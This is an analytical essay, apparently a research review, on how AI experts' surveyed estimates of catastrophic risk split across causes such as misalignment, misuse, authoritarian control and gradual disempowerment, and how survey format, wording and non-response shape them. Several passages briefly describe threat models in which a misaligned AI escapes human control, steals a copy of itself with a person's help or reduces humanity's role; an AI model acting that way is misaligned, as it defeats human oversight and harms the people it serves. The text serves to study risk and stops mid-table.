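# Do AI experts who agree on catastrophic risk agree on how it would happen? Evidence from survey questions on specific scenarios

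## What would it mean for experts to agree on more than the total risk?

Since 2016, several research groups have asked experts how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The answers usually reach the public as one number. For instance, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median answer among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. A headline estimate is a single probability like this one, which doesn't specify how AI would cause the disaster.

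Two experts who both put the total risk at 5% may be picturing different disasters, such as a machine that escapes its makers or a terrorist with an engineered virus. Experts agree on more than the total if they give similar answers about what would cause the disaster, when they expect AI powerful enough to cause it, and how hard they think it is to make such AI safe. They could agree on these questions whether or not their estimates of the total risk are similar.

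Some of the evidence comes from scenario items, which are survey questions that each describe one specific way AI could do great harm, usually in a single line. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about eleven of them, including one about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A threat model is a fuller account of who or what causes the harm, and by which steps. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides a threat model into a development model (how people come to build powerful AI) and a risk model (how that AI then leads to catastrophe). Most scenario items give only the culprit and the outcome, so respondents may imagine different steps between them.

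### The main scenarios

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The catastrophic version of misalignment is loss of control, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They argue that this would require a system to have the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity.

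Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. The other standard worry is weapons, especially biological ones.

Authoritarian control is harder to define. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world locked into harmful conditions, such as a stable, global authoritarian regime. This counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. It is a form of disempowerment, in which humanity permanently and severely loses control over its future.

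Humanity could also lose its influence gradually, without a coup or an AI rebellion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because they depend on people to function. If AI takes over the labour and thinking, that dependence ends. One of their examples is a state funded by taxes on AI profits, which has little incentive to represent its citizens. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as an overt AI takeover, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions build up until they cross a critical threshold.

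AI could also contribute to a war between great powers, or a system could do serious damage by accident, without any person or AI system intending harm. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They think accidents are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment.

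These scenarios can overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal a copy of itself, which Shah and colleagues would count as both misalignment and misuse. Bengio and colleagues note that a person could also instruct an AI system to undermine human control. Survey categories add further ambiguity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the closest category to authoritarian control is "power centralization", which also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who rates it highly may be thinking of dictators or of monopolies.

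Separating the causes of catastrophe matters mainly because they have different remedies, so two experts with the same estimate of total risk could reasonably oppose each other's safety plans. To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues propose keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors through security, monitoring and restrictions on access. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training and safeguards that treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop gradual disempowerment. Remedies can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, since an AI system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want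 something terrible.

### Same total, different danger

Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and each divides those 5 percentage points between two causes that do not overlap.

| | Misaligned AI | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Expert B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Smaller figure | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The two experts give the same total, 5 points, but they agree on the cause of only 1.5 of those points. This overlap is the sum of the smaller figures for each cause, which are 0.5 points for misaligned AI and 1 point for misuse. The remaining 3.5 points in each estimate come from a danger that the other expert considers much less likely.

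Experts can also disagree about the total risk but agree about how a catastrophe would happen. Expert C says 20%, with 16 points on misaligned AI and 4 on misuse. Expert D says 1%, with 0.8 points on misaligned AI and 0.2 on misuse. Both give misaligned AI four fifths of the risk, but reporting only their totals would make them look like opposite camps, since C's is twenty times D's.

The size of the overlap also depends on how finely the causes are divided. Suppose two experts each put 4 points on misaligned AI, but one expects a sudden takeover by a single system and the other a slow failure across many. They overlap by 4 points if misalignment is one category, but may not overlap at all if it is split into two. Splitting a category can lower the overlap or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The headline estimate puts everything in one category, which is partly why it makes experts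 look so united. DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* sorts threat models for misaligned AI by technical cause and by the path to catastrophe, and concludes that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest. That could well be true for broad categories but not for narrow ones.

Experts who agree on the total risk and its cause can still disagree about timing and difficulty. Two experts might both put the risk at 5% and attribute all of it to misalignment. One gives a 10% chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives this century, and a 50% chance that it ends in catastrophe if it does. The other gives a 50% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Both pairs multiply to 5%, but the first expert thinks the problem is very hard and probably won't come up this century, while the second thinks it is fairly tractable and quite likely to come up.

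### Three ways to ask

How much of this a survey can pick up depends on the form of the answers. Scenario items come in three main formats.

The simplest kind of question asks for a rating of concern. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of their eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, on a four-step scale from none to extreme. Ratings are easy to give, and they show which scenarios concern people most. But they can't be added up to a total risk, and a respondent can rate all eleven scenarios as extreme. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that a scenario may worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the ratings cannot separate these reasons. Someone who thinks deepfakes are nearly certain and moderately harmful might give them the same rating as engineered viruses, which they consider unlikely but devastating.

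Verbal scales can also make agreement look deeper than it is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth endorsed both statements. Field also found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Experts from both clusters can agree that researchers should be concerned but mean rather different things by it.

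A probability for each cause is more informative. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which anonymous experts see each other's ratings and reasons and may revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. These numbers can be compared directly. If one expert gives a cause 4% and another gives it 0.5%, the first estimate is eight times the second. But the comparison depends on how the outcomes are defined. In this study a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also point out that their categories overlap and that experts may have pictured different routes to the same threshold. They did not ask for the probability that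 at least one of the catastrophes would happen, and adding up the separate answers would not give it, because some disasters would be counted twice.

The remaining format is a conditional probability. The respondent supposes that AI has already caused a catastrophe, and then divides 100% among the possible causes. In symbols,

P(cause | catastrophe) = P(catastrophe from that cause) ÷ P(catastrophe).

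For Expert A, this gives 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, on misaligned AI, and for Expert B it gives 10%. Experts C and D, who looked far apart before, both come out at 80%. This format is the best suited to comparing how experts think a catastrophe would happen, because it removes the total risk from the comparison. It doesn't show how worried each expert is, and Expert D's 80% represents less than a 1% chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also requires sceptics to describe in some detail an event they consider very unlikely, so their answers may be rough.

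### Medians, means and spread

Survey reports rarely print every answer. They give the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or the mean, which is the average. A few very high answers raise the mean but barely change the median, which is why the AI researchers with a median of 5% had a mean of 9%. A common measure of spread, or how far apart the answers are, is the interquartile range, the gap between the bottom and top of the middle half of the answers.

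For questions about specific scenarios, the spread of experts' answers matters at least as much as the median. Three experts could each put the total risk at 5% but each think a different cause is most likely.

| | Misaligned AI | Misuse | War | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert E | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Expert F | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Expert G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
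| Mean | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5 |

The medians for the three causes add up to 1.5, less than a third of the median total. This happens without anyone making a mistake, because the median for each cause doesn't reflect the high estimate of the one expert who takes that cause most seriously. The medians can also add up to more than the median total. If three experts each put 3 points on two of the three causes, and each leaves out a different one, every cause has a median of 3. The medians then add up to 9, although every expert's total is 6.

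No one in the group considers the three causes equally likely, but the same table could suggest that they do, because all three causes have the same median and the same mean. Only the spread of answers, from 0.5 to 4 in every column, shows the disagreement.

Means do add up, but only if the causes do not overlap and the same people answer about all of them. Surveys often don't meet the second condition. Grace and colleagues gave most of their questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short, and the experts in the Delphi study rated the likelihood only of risks in their own areas. The overlap calculation for Experts A and B requires each person's figure for every cause, so we can usually only estimate from published averages how much a group's answers overlap.

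### Who answers, and what would count as agreement

Four kinds of respondent come up repeatedly. Authors at AI conferences have published research at venues such as NeurIPS and ICML and know the technology first-hand, though Grace and colleagues caution that their expertise is in AI research, not forecasting. AI safety specialists study how advanced AI could do harm and how to prevent it, and many presumably chose the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews a 2022 contest, the XPT, that brought them together with subject experts. Mixed panels combine several kinds of respondent. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for example, repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

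If experts agreed on more than the total risk, members of the same group would assign similar shares of it to each cause. Different groups would rank the same causes highest, even where their totals differ twentyfold, as with Experts C and D. They would also roughly agree on the expected dates and on how hard it is to make AI safe. Similar totals would be weaker evidence of agreement if the shares for every cause varied widely, or if one group's leading danger ranked near the bottom of another's list. Experts could also agree on the cause but differ by decades on the date, and would then share only part of a threat model.

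Closely matching answers are better evidence that experts share a view of how a catastrophe would happen when the experts rate some causes as more likely than others. If every expert gave 20% to each of five causes, their answers would match exactly, but that might only be because none of them could judge which causes were more likely.

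## What headline risk do AI researchers report, and how firm is it?

The 5% figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. About 18,500 invitations reached a working address, and 2,778 researchers took part, a response rate of 15%. The survey took about 16 minutes, and each participant could claim $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. In a pilot, payment had substantially increased the number of responses.

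The invitation was deliberately vague, giving the topic as the future of AI progress without mentioning risk, so people who worry about AI had no obvious reason to accept more often than people who don't. The survey then randomly assigned each person's questions and, when a question had several versions, which version they saw. This helps in judging how firm the answers are, because if two large random groups see differently worded versions of a question and give clearly different numbers, the wording is the likely reason.

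### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Almost every respondent answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. Thirty-eight percent gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

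Later in the survey, each respondent got one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
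| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median estimate was 5%, but the answers varied widely. On the question about AI advances that set no deadline, the middle half of the estimates spanned 19 percentage points. Since no estimate can be below zero, at least a quarter of the respondents must have put the risk at 19% or more, while at least half put it at 5% or less.

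Researchers who give high estimates can also be optimistic overall. On the HLMI question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%.

### Earlier rounds and other surveys

The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But Grace and colleagues report that the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and that the share of respondents who gave the outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. People tend to use round numbers when they guess at small probabilities, so the median can stay at 5% even when opinions change a fair amount.

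Answers to the extinction questions show no similar fall, though, so it's hard to conclude that researchers became less worried. In 2022, 149 people estimated the extinction risk from AI advances in general, with a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%. Another 162 estimated the risk from human inability to control AI, with a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5%. Both means are within about a point of the 2023 results. The survey grew from two venues to six between 2022 and 2023, but the 2023 respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else. The clearest change since 2016 is that researchers have become less hopeful, with the median probability of an extremely good outcome falling from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both 2022 and 2023.

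Other surveys of similar people have produced lower numbers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, describes a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. It used the same five outcomes as ESPAI, and the median probability for the extremely bad one was 2%. The ESPAI rounds before and after it both gave 5%.

Julian Michael and colleagues, in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), asked 327 computational linguists whether they agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of these, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. This result is hard to compare with a median of 5%, because someone who thinks such a catastrophe has a 5% chance could reasonably call it plausible or implausible. The statement also specified AI systems' decisions as the cause, so a researcher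 who mainly fears terrorists using AI might disagree with it and still give a high headline estimate.

A fourth ESPAI round took place in 2024. Katja Grace, who has led all four, wrote in October 2025 that its results were coming soon, in an AI Impacts post called *FAQ* that defends the survey's methods. That was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026. The 2023 answers are now three years old, and researchers may well have changed their minds since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap may not reflect a change of opinion, and a preference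 about speed is not a risk estimate.

### When the part is larger than the whole

The chance that a house burns down because of faulty wiring can't be higher than the chance that it burns down at all. The same rule applies to the ESPAI questions. If humans go extinct because they couldn't control advanced AI, then they have gone extinct because of AI advances, so

P(extinction or disempowerment through inability to control AI) ≤ P(extinction or disempowerment through any AI advance).

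The general question also covers misuse, war and gradual disempowerment, which can only add to the risk. If one group of people had answered both questions consistently, the median and mean for inability to control would have been no higher than those for the general question. Instead, the median was 10% for inability to control and 5% for the general question, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%.

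No individual respondent broke the rule, because different random groups answered the two questions. Some of the gap could therefore be luck, since the group asked about control might have happened to contain more worried people. But the effect is probably real. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the 3.2-point difference in means at about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred tries. The 2022 groups also differed in the same direction, although they were too small to be convincing by themselves.

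The gap between the two questions is also smaller than it looks from the medians. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the general question gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of respondents to the question about control. That difference of about four percentage points took the share past half, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The median doubled mostly because respondents tend to choose round numbers such as these.

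The gap may reflect the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more likely than the general category it belongs to because the story is easier to imagine. Respondents can picture "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" more easily than "future AI advances." Some respondents may instead have read the question about control as a conditional, and estimated how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control advanced AI. That probability can be higher than the overall risk without contradiction. The survey data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

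These answers can't be used to work out how much of the headline risk comes from loss of control. Subtracting the estimate for loss of control from the total should leave the risk from everything else, but it leaves minus 5 points with the medians and minus 3.2 with the means. Researchers may attribute nearly all of the risk to loss of control, in which case the two averages would be almost equal without wording effects, and a modest effect could push one past the other. But the same results could come from people who think mainly of misuse when a question names no mechanism, and who raise their estimate when a question describes machines that nobody can control.

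The answers to the HLMI question are also hard to reconcile with the others. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general extinction question, even though an extremely bad outcome should include extinction and permanent disempowerment, and assuming that HLMI exists should, if anything, make these more likely. This time, the people who answered the extinction question had also answered the HLMI question. Some of them may expect a catastrophe from AI that falls short of HLMI, or may classify disempowerment as merely bad. The format probably matters as well. On the HLMI question, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, three of them good or neutral, so giving more to disaster meant giving less to something else. A question that mentions only disaster doesn't require that trade-off.

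### Percentages and odds

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports a much larger format effect. The researchers asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI in different ways. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were almost a million times lower. A millionfold reduction would turn an estimate of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

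In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons for thinking that AI researchers' estimates are much less sensitive to the answer format than the estimates in this study. If they were similarly sensitive, the 5% would be very weak evidence of what researchers believe. But someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels they must enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it's hard to see how they would arrive at 5. Many respondents also gave much higher answers, and if 5% really means a tiny fraction of a percent, it's unclear what those who wrote 10% or 50% could have meant. As far as she knows, only this study has observed the effect, and nobody has shown that answers in odds are more reliable.

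These replies deal well with the idea that researchers rounded up a tiny number they already had in mind, but less well with the possibility that many people have no settled number and take one from the question's format.

Grace also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about AI risk would give lower numbers, because they would have come across such examples. These researchers instead give somewhat higher numbers, with a median of 9% on the extinction questions. But this is weak evidence. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge about a similar comparison, people may think a lot about the subject because they are worried. A direct test would give a random half of the next ESPAI sample the question in odds.

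A format effect of this kind might matter little when comparing experts' views on causes. If answering in odds made a respondent divide every estimate by a thousand, a respondent who attributed 80% of the total risk to misaligned AI would still do so. The wording effect in the question about control is far smaller but more troublesome for this comparison, because it seems to raise the estimate for whichever cause the question names.

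### Would the people who didn't answer have said the same?

About 85% of the invited researchers didn't take part. If they were less worried than those who did, the headline estimate is too high.

Grace and her colleagues have reasonable evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that unconcerned researchers saw questions about extinction and quit. Of the people who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even if the missing people were all among the least concerned, the median would still be 5%. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could have seen at most the first three pages, of which only the third mentions extinction.

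The other worry is that people with strong views about AI risk were more likely to accept the survey invitation. Grace thinks AI safety researchers probably were, but that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that the median on the extinction questions was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". These people are unlikely to have taken the survey to warn about AI risk.

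Having thought little about the topic makes these respondents unlikely to be campaigners, but it also makes their 5% a first impression rather than an expert judgement. The survey illustrated "very little" thought with the words "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little" with the topic having come up in conversation a few times. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubts that most people who answer such surveys analyse the risk carefully, and notes that nobody asks them to back up their predictions.

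Grace argues that it would take massive bias for the headline result to come from who responded. This depends on what the result is supposed to be. On the HLMI question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the share among the people who didn't respond were below about 49%, the median for everyone invited would be under 5%, since

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 49% ≈ 50%.

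A nine-point gap between people who take a survey and people who don't would not be extraordinary, but it would take a far larger gap to bring the median close to zero. So the survey is good evidence that many AI researchers consider the risk worth taking seriously, and weaker evidence that the typical figure is 5% rather than, say, 3%.

Grace and colleagues compared public information about samples of respondents and non-respondents, and the differences they found would not all affect the extinction estimate in the same way. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but the median extinction estimate was 5% in both industry and academia. People in Asia were also less likely to respond, and researchers who had studied there gave a median of 10%, so a representative sample might be slightly more worried in that respect.

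Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspects that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email. She is partly right about who responds, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. But Grace and colleagues found that their views were hardly different, with 59% giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with at least twenty years in their current field.

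Some researchers decline to take part because of their opinions. Dietterich read the questions and declined, objecting that many took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and that some required him to assume HLMI would arrive. In 2024 Grace gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could explain why. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. These responses are far too few to estimate how common that attitude is.

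*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how much strong self-selection can affect estimates. The organisers asked attendees at a Harvard event about AI risk, a very different group from the ESPAI sample, an adapted version of the general extinction question. The mean answer before the event began was 50.5%, about three times the ESPAI mean. Self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap, because the organisers also changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked the question more than two years later.

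Mitchell also objects that the six venues don't include FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this. Researchers who publish there are AI experts too, and may well picture different disasters from people who publish at NeurIPS. Inviting them could change the mix of dangers behind the estimate even if the median stayed at 5%.

### What did respondents imagine?

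Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism." He also objected that the scenarios left unclear what the hypothetical AI could do and when. He thinks this vagueness draws attention away from harms AI is already causing.

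Grace answered that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them, though it shouldn't exclude everything else. She said the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful".

Her answer is a good defence of asking the question. If many researchers give a disaster at least a 5% chance, the public has reason to want the risk investigated, whatever scenario each researcher has in mind. But her answer doesn't address van Erven's point about mechanism, because even if the researchers' different concerns together justify caution, as they may, the precautions needed depend on the scenario.

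Grace had conceded much of this by 2025. The AI Impacts FAQ lists as one of the survey's most serious limitations that it isn't clear which "extremely bad outcomes" the experts imagine. AI Impacts included disempowerment in the extinction questions to cover every outcome that would effectively end humanity's story, whether or not anyone survived, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Grace suspects the fraction may be low, since some respondents wrote in other disasters when they had the chance, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about problems other than extinction. She adds that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes than "permanent and severe human disempowerment" does.

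In the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues suggested that most of the probability on "extremely bad" outcomes might be for extinction or comparable disempowerment rather than something milder, because the HLMI question and the extinction questions had similar medians. The gap between the means, 9% and 16.2%, weakens this argument. Even if the figures matched exactly, respondents might have had different events in mind.

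Respondents also seem to have distinguished their own worries from other people's. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, about 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". In the same survey, a majority gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These answers are compatible if researchers think the public fears the wrong things, but Grace and colleagues didn't ask which fears respondents had in mind.

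## Which AI scenarios worry researchers most?

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about half of the respondents (1,345 people) rated how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years.

The table lists the scenarios in their published order, from the most "extreme" ratings to the fewest. The percentages also include "substantial" ratings, the next level down, so they don't fall steadily down the column.

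| Place | Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| 4 | AI systems worsen economic inequality by benefiting some people far more than others | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
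| 6 | Bias in AI systems makes unjust situations worse, for instance in hiring | over 30% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | over 30% |
| 8 | People spend more time with AI systems and less with each other | over 30% |
| 9 | Near-full automation of labour leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | over 30% |
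| 11 | Near-full automation of labour makes people struggle to find meaning | over 30% |

Grace and her co-authors printed exact shares for only six of the scenarios and showed the rest in a chart, but they reported that each scenario was a substantial or extreme concern for more than 30% of respondents. In an earlier version of the paper, they counted six scenarios that passed 50%. Five of those must be the top five in the table, which leaves room for only one more. So at least one of the two misalignment scenarios, in seventh and tenth place, got between 30% and 50%, and perhaps both did.

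The headline questions were about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the scenarios closest to those outcomes are mostly in the lower half of the table. Catastrophe from misaligned AI is seventh. The ninth and tenth scenarios describe people losing their economic power or their say in decisions, as in gradual disempowerment. Authoritarian control is the main exception, but only if respondents imagined a global, permanent regime.

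Respondents could also write in a scenario of their own. Only 115 did, and 75% of them rated it a substantial or extreme concern. The high percentage isn't very informative, because people are unlikely to add a scenario that doesn't worry them.

When AI Impacts summarised the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers argued about the 15% response rate. One commenter pointed out that non-response distorts comparisons between questions less than it distorts the answers themselves. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, they would probably raise the ratings of many scenarios at once and leave the order much the same. This seems right for the gap between deepfakes and loss of meaning, but less so for scenarios that particular groups care about, such as AI bias, since the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences.

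### What does "concern" measure?

Two of the top five scenarios involve people deliberately using AI for harm, by building weapons or controlling a population. Both got 73%, and the misalignment scenarios scored lower. But the ratings don't show that researchers think misuse is more likely than misalignment to end in extinction.

Part of the problem is the wording. The fifth scenario, in which AI helps a dangerous group make a powerful tool, covers a tool that kills a dozen people as well as one that kills a billion. A single dictatorship with good surveillance software would fit the third. But the seventh scenario, on misalignment, uses the word "catastrophe", so respondents were comparing misuse of any severity with only the most severe misalignment. If they had instead compared "AI systems do things their developers didn't intend" with "terrorists use AI to cause a catastrophe", the order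 might well have reversed.

Grace and colleagues suspect a similar effect in the figures on jobs. Their figure for economic powerlessness was 47%, while 68% of American voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll were concerned about mass unemployment. They suggest that people may consider powerlessness, the more extreme outcome, less likely. The evidence is mixed, though, because only 50% in a YouGov poll were concerned about AI replacing jobs, which sounds milder than mass unemployment.

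The other problem is that the ratings mix likelihood with severity. Suppose a researcher multiplies the two, using invented units of harm.

| | Chance of happening | Typical harm | Chance × harm | Chance of causing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 90% | 10 | 9 | 0% |
| Dangerous groups | 20% | 40 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Misaligned AI catastrophe | 2% | 300 | 6 | 1% |

This researcher is most concerned about deepfakes and least concerned about misaligned AI, but thinks misaligned AI is ten times as likely as dangerous groups to cause extinction. Their concern ratings would therefore rank dangerous groups above misaligned AI, the reverse of their extinction estimates.

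A weakness of the example is that it treats a catastrophe from misaligned AI as only thirty times as bad as deepfakes. If half of such catastrophes end in extinction, as the table implies, most people would choose a far larger number, and misaligned AI would then rank first even at a 2% chance. The blogger thezvi makes a similar objection to the real results in *AI Impacts Survey*. He says anyone who puts a 10% chance on extinction from AI ought to be extremely concerned about it, and he finds it absurd that deepfakes ranked first.

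He is probably right that the respondents weren't multiplying probability by harm. He offers two other explanations. People may have social reasons for saying they are concerned, or they may think of current AI when asked what concerns them and of something far more powerful when asked about HLMI. The order of the questions makes the second explanation plausible. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, the respondents who rated the scenarios did so before the survey mentioned extinction.

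The time limit may also have mattered. The concern ratings covered the next thirty years, but most respondents were asked about extinction with no deadline. A researcher who expects dangerously powerful AI only in the 2080s could have little concern about it before 2053 and still put the eventual risk at 5%. That can't explain everything, since the same survey's combined forecast was a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2047.

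The published order is also a small clue to how respondents used the "extreme" rating. More of them had at least substantial concern about dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses than about inequality, but inequality drew more "extreme" ratings. If respondents had reserved "extreme" for the scenarios with the worst possible outcomes, engineered viruses should have drawn far more of those ratings than inequality. Respondents may instead have used "extreme" for harms they consider nearly certain or can already see.

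The survey also doesn't show that researchers think misalignment is the likelier route to extinction. It included a question about extinction through human inability to control AI, with a median answer of 10%, but no equivalent question about terrorists or dictators. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues allows a better comparison because it collected probability estimates.

### Do the people with high estimates have different worries?

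The ratings would be much more useful alongside each person's overall risk estimate. Grace and her co-authors published no such comparison, and AI Impacts' results page doesn't have one either. In his review, the blogger thezvi asked for something similar, a breakdown of which expectations about the future go with which worries. Field wrote in 2025 that data were lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

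Anyone could fill this gap, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the full set of anonymised answers. Almost everyone who rated the scenarios also answered the question about the long-run effects of HLMI. By a rough calculation, about 640 of them should also have answered the general extinction question, since the survey assigned that question and the scenarios independently.

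The simplest analysis would group respondents by their overall estimate of catastrophic risk, say below 1%, around 5%, and 10% or more, and give the share of each group who rated each scenario an extreme concern. If concern about misaligned AI rose steeply from the lowest group to the highest, while concern about viruses and dictators barely changed, the high estimates would seem to come mostly from fear of misalignment. If concern about viruses and dictators rose instead, misuse would probably account for a good part of the estimated risk.

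Ratings for all eleven scenarios might also rise together. This could mean that people with high estimates are more pessimistic about AI in general, or just that some people tend to choose the strongest option. An analyst could check for this by subtracting each person's average rating from their individual ratings, to see which scenarios worry that person more or less than usual.

The respondents who gave exactly 5% would be the most interesting group, because their ratings would show whether people who agree on the total risk also worry about the same scenarios. Even with similar ratings, they could divide the 5% differently among those scenarios.

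### Naming a single worry

A team at University College London (UCL) asked a simpler question. In summer 2024, it emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from researchers with AI papers on the preprint server arXiv. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited, from researchers working in more than 90 countries. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) first reported the survey, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the answers in detail.

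One question read "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank box. The 3,718 people who filled it in wrote about a very wide range of problems, which the team sorted by hand into about fifty categories. The largest were these:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
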